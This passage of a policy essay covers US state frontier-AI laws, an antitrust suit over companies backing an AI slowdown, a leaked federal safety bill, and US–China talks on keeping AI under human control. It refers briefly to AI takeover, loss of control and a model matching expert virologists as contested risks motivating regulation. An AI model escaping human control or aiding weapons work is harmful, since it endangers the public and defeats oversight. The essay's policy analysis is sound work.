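The states' emphasis on disclosure fits these answers fairly well. Illinois departed from them by requiring audits, which shows that a mandate was politically feasible less than 18 months after the study. It is not yet known whether the audits will reduce any risk. The panel was small, and the experts judged what could pass and work in the United States in early 2025. A measure that ranks low for feasibility could still help the most if adopted.

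Romanosky and colleagues also suggest legal safe harbours to protect outside researchers who look for dangerous flaws in AI systems. These would be useful however fast AI advances. They would also let more people test the systems, which addresses Lofgren's complaint that the science is undeveloped.

### The slowdown and the lawsuit

By September 2026 the debate had moved from disclosure to the pace of AI development, and the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's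 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

The suit exposes a difficulty with slowing down by agreement. The racing companies in Gan's model would all be better off under a common slower pace, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need an agreement, but none of the state laws does this.

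The subscribers' case resembles a wider complaint that talk of catastrophe benefits the leading companies. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that would favour it. The evidence for this complaint is mixed. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought SB 1047, which counts against the idea that they wanted regulation to protect them. The state laws also exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. But a slowdown, unlike a disclosure rule, could preserve the leaders' position, so critics have good reason to ask who would be allowed to catch up.

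On 16 October, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the leaked bill, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

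The imminence test would work for a model that was visibly helping someone build a weapon, but it is poorly suited to a takeoff, where the danger may come from what a system will help build six months later. But a government that could block any model on suspicion would have enormous power over a major industry, and the evidence for takeover is still contested. How much weight a court should give a forecast is part of an old dispute about whether probability estimates are fit for policy.

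The bill could also have eliminated Illinois's audit requirement. All three states let companies comply through an equivalent federal standard, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. That condition prevents companies from using a weaker federal standard to avoid the audits, but it would give no protection if Congress overrode the state law itself.

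Critics still call the risk speculative, as Lofgren did in 2024. They are right that no AI catastrophe has happened and that the case for extinction depends on arguments about systems that do not exist. Their objection is weaker against laws that set the threshold at 50 people, particularly for biological weapons, now that a model has matched expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It is strongest against a costly slowdown in AI development, which is hard to justify by the risk of smaller disasters alone.

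A slowdown in one country would also depend on what other countries did. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

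Neither government has said what would count as losing control, so either could claim to be keeping its word while racing ahead. The incident channel is more concrete, and it could help in a takeoff that lasted months if officials used it promptly. It would still need a shared definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, both of which the American states had to write into their laws.
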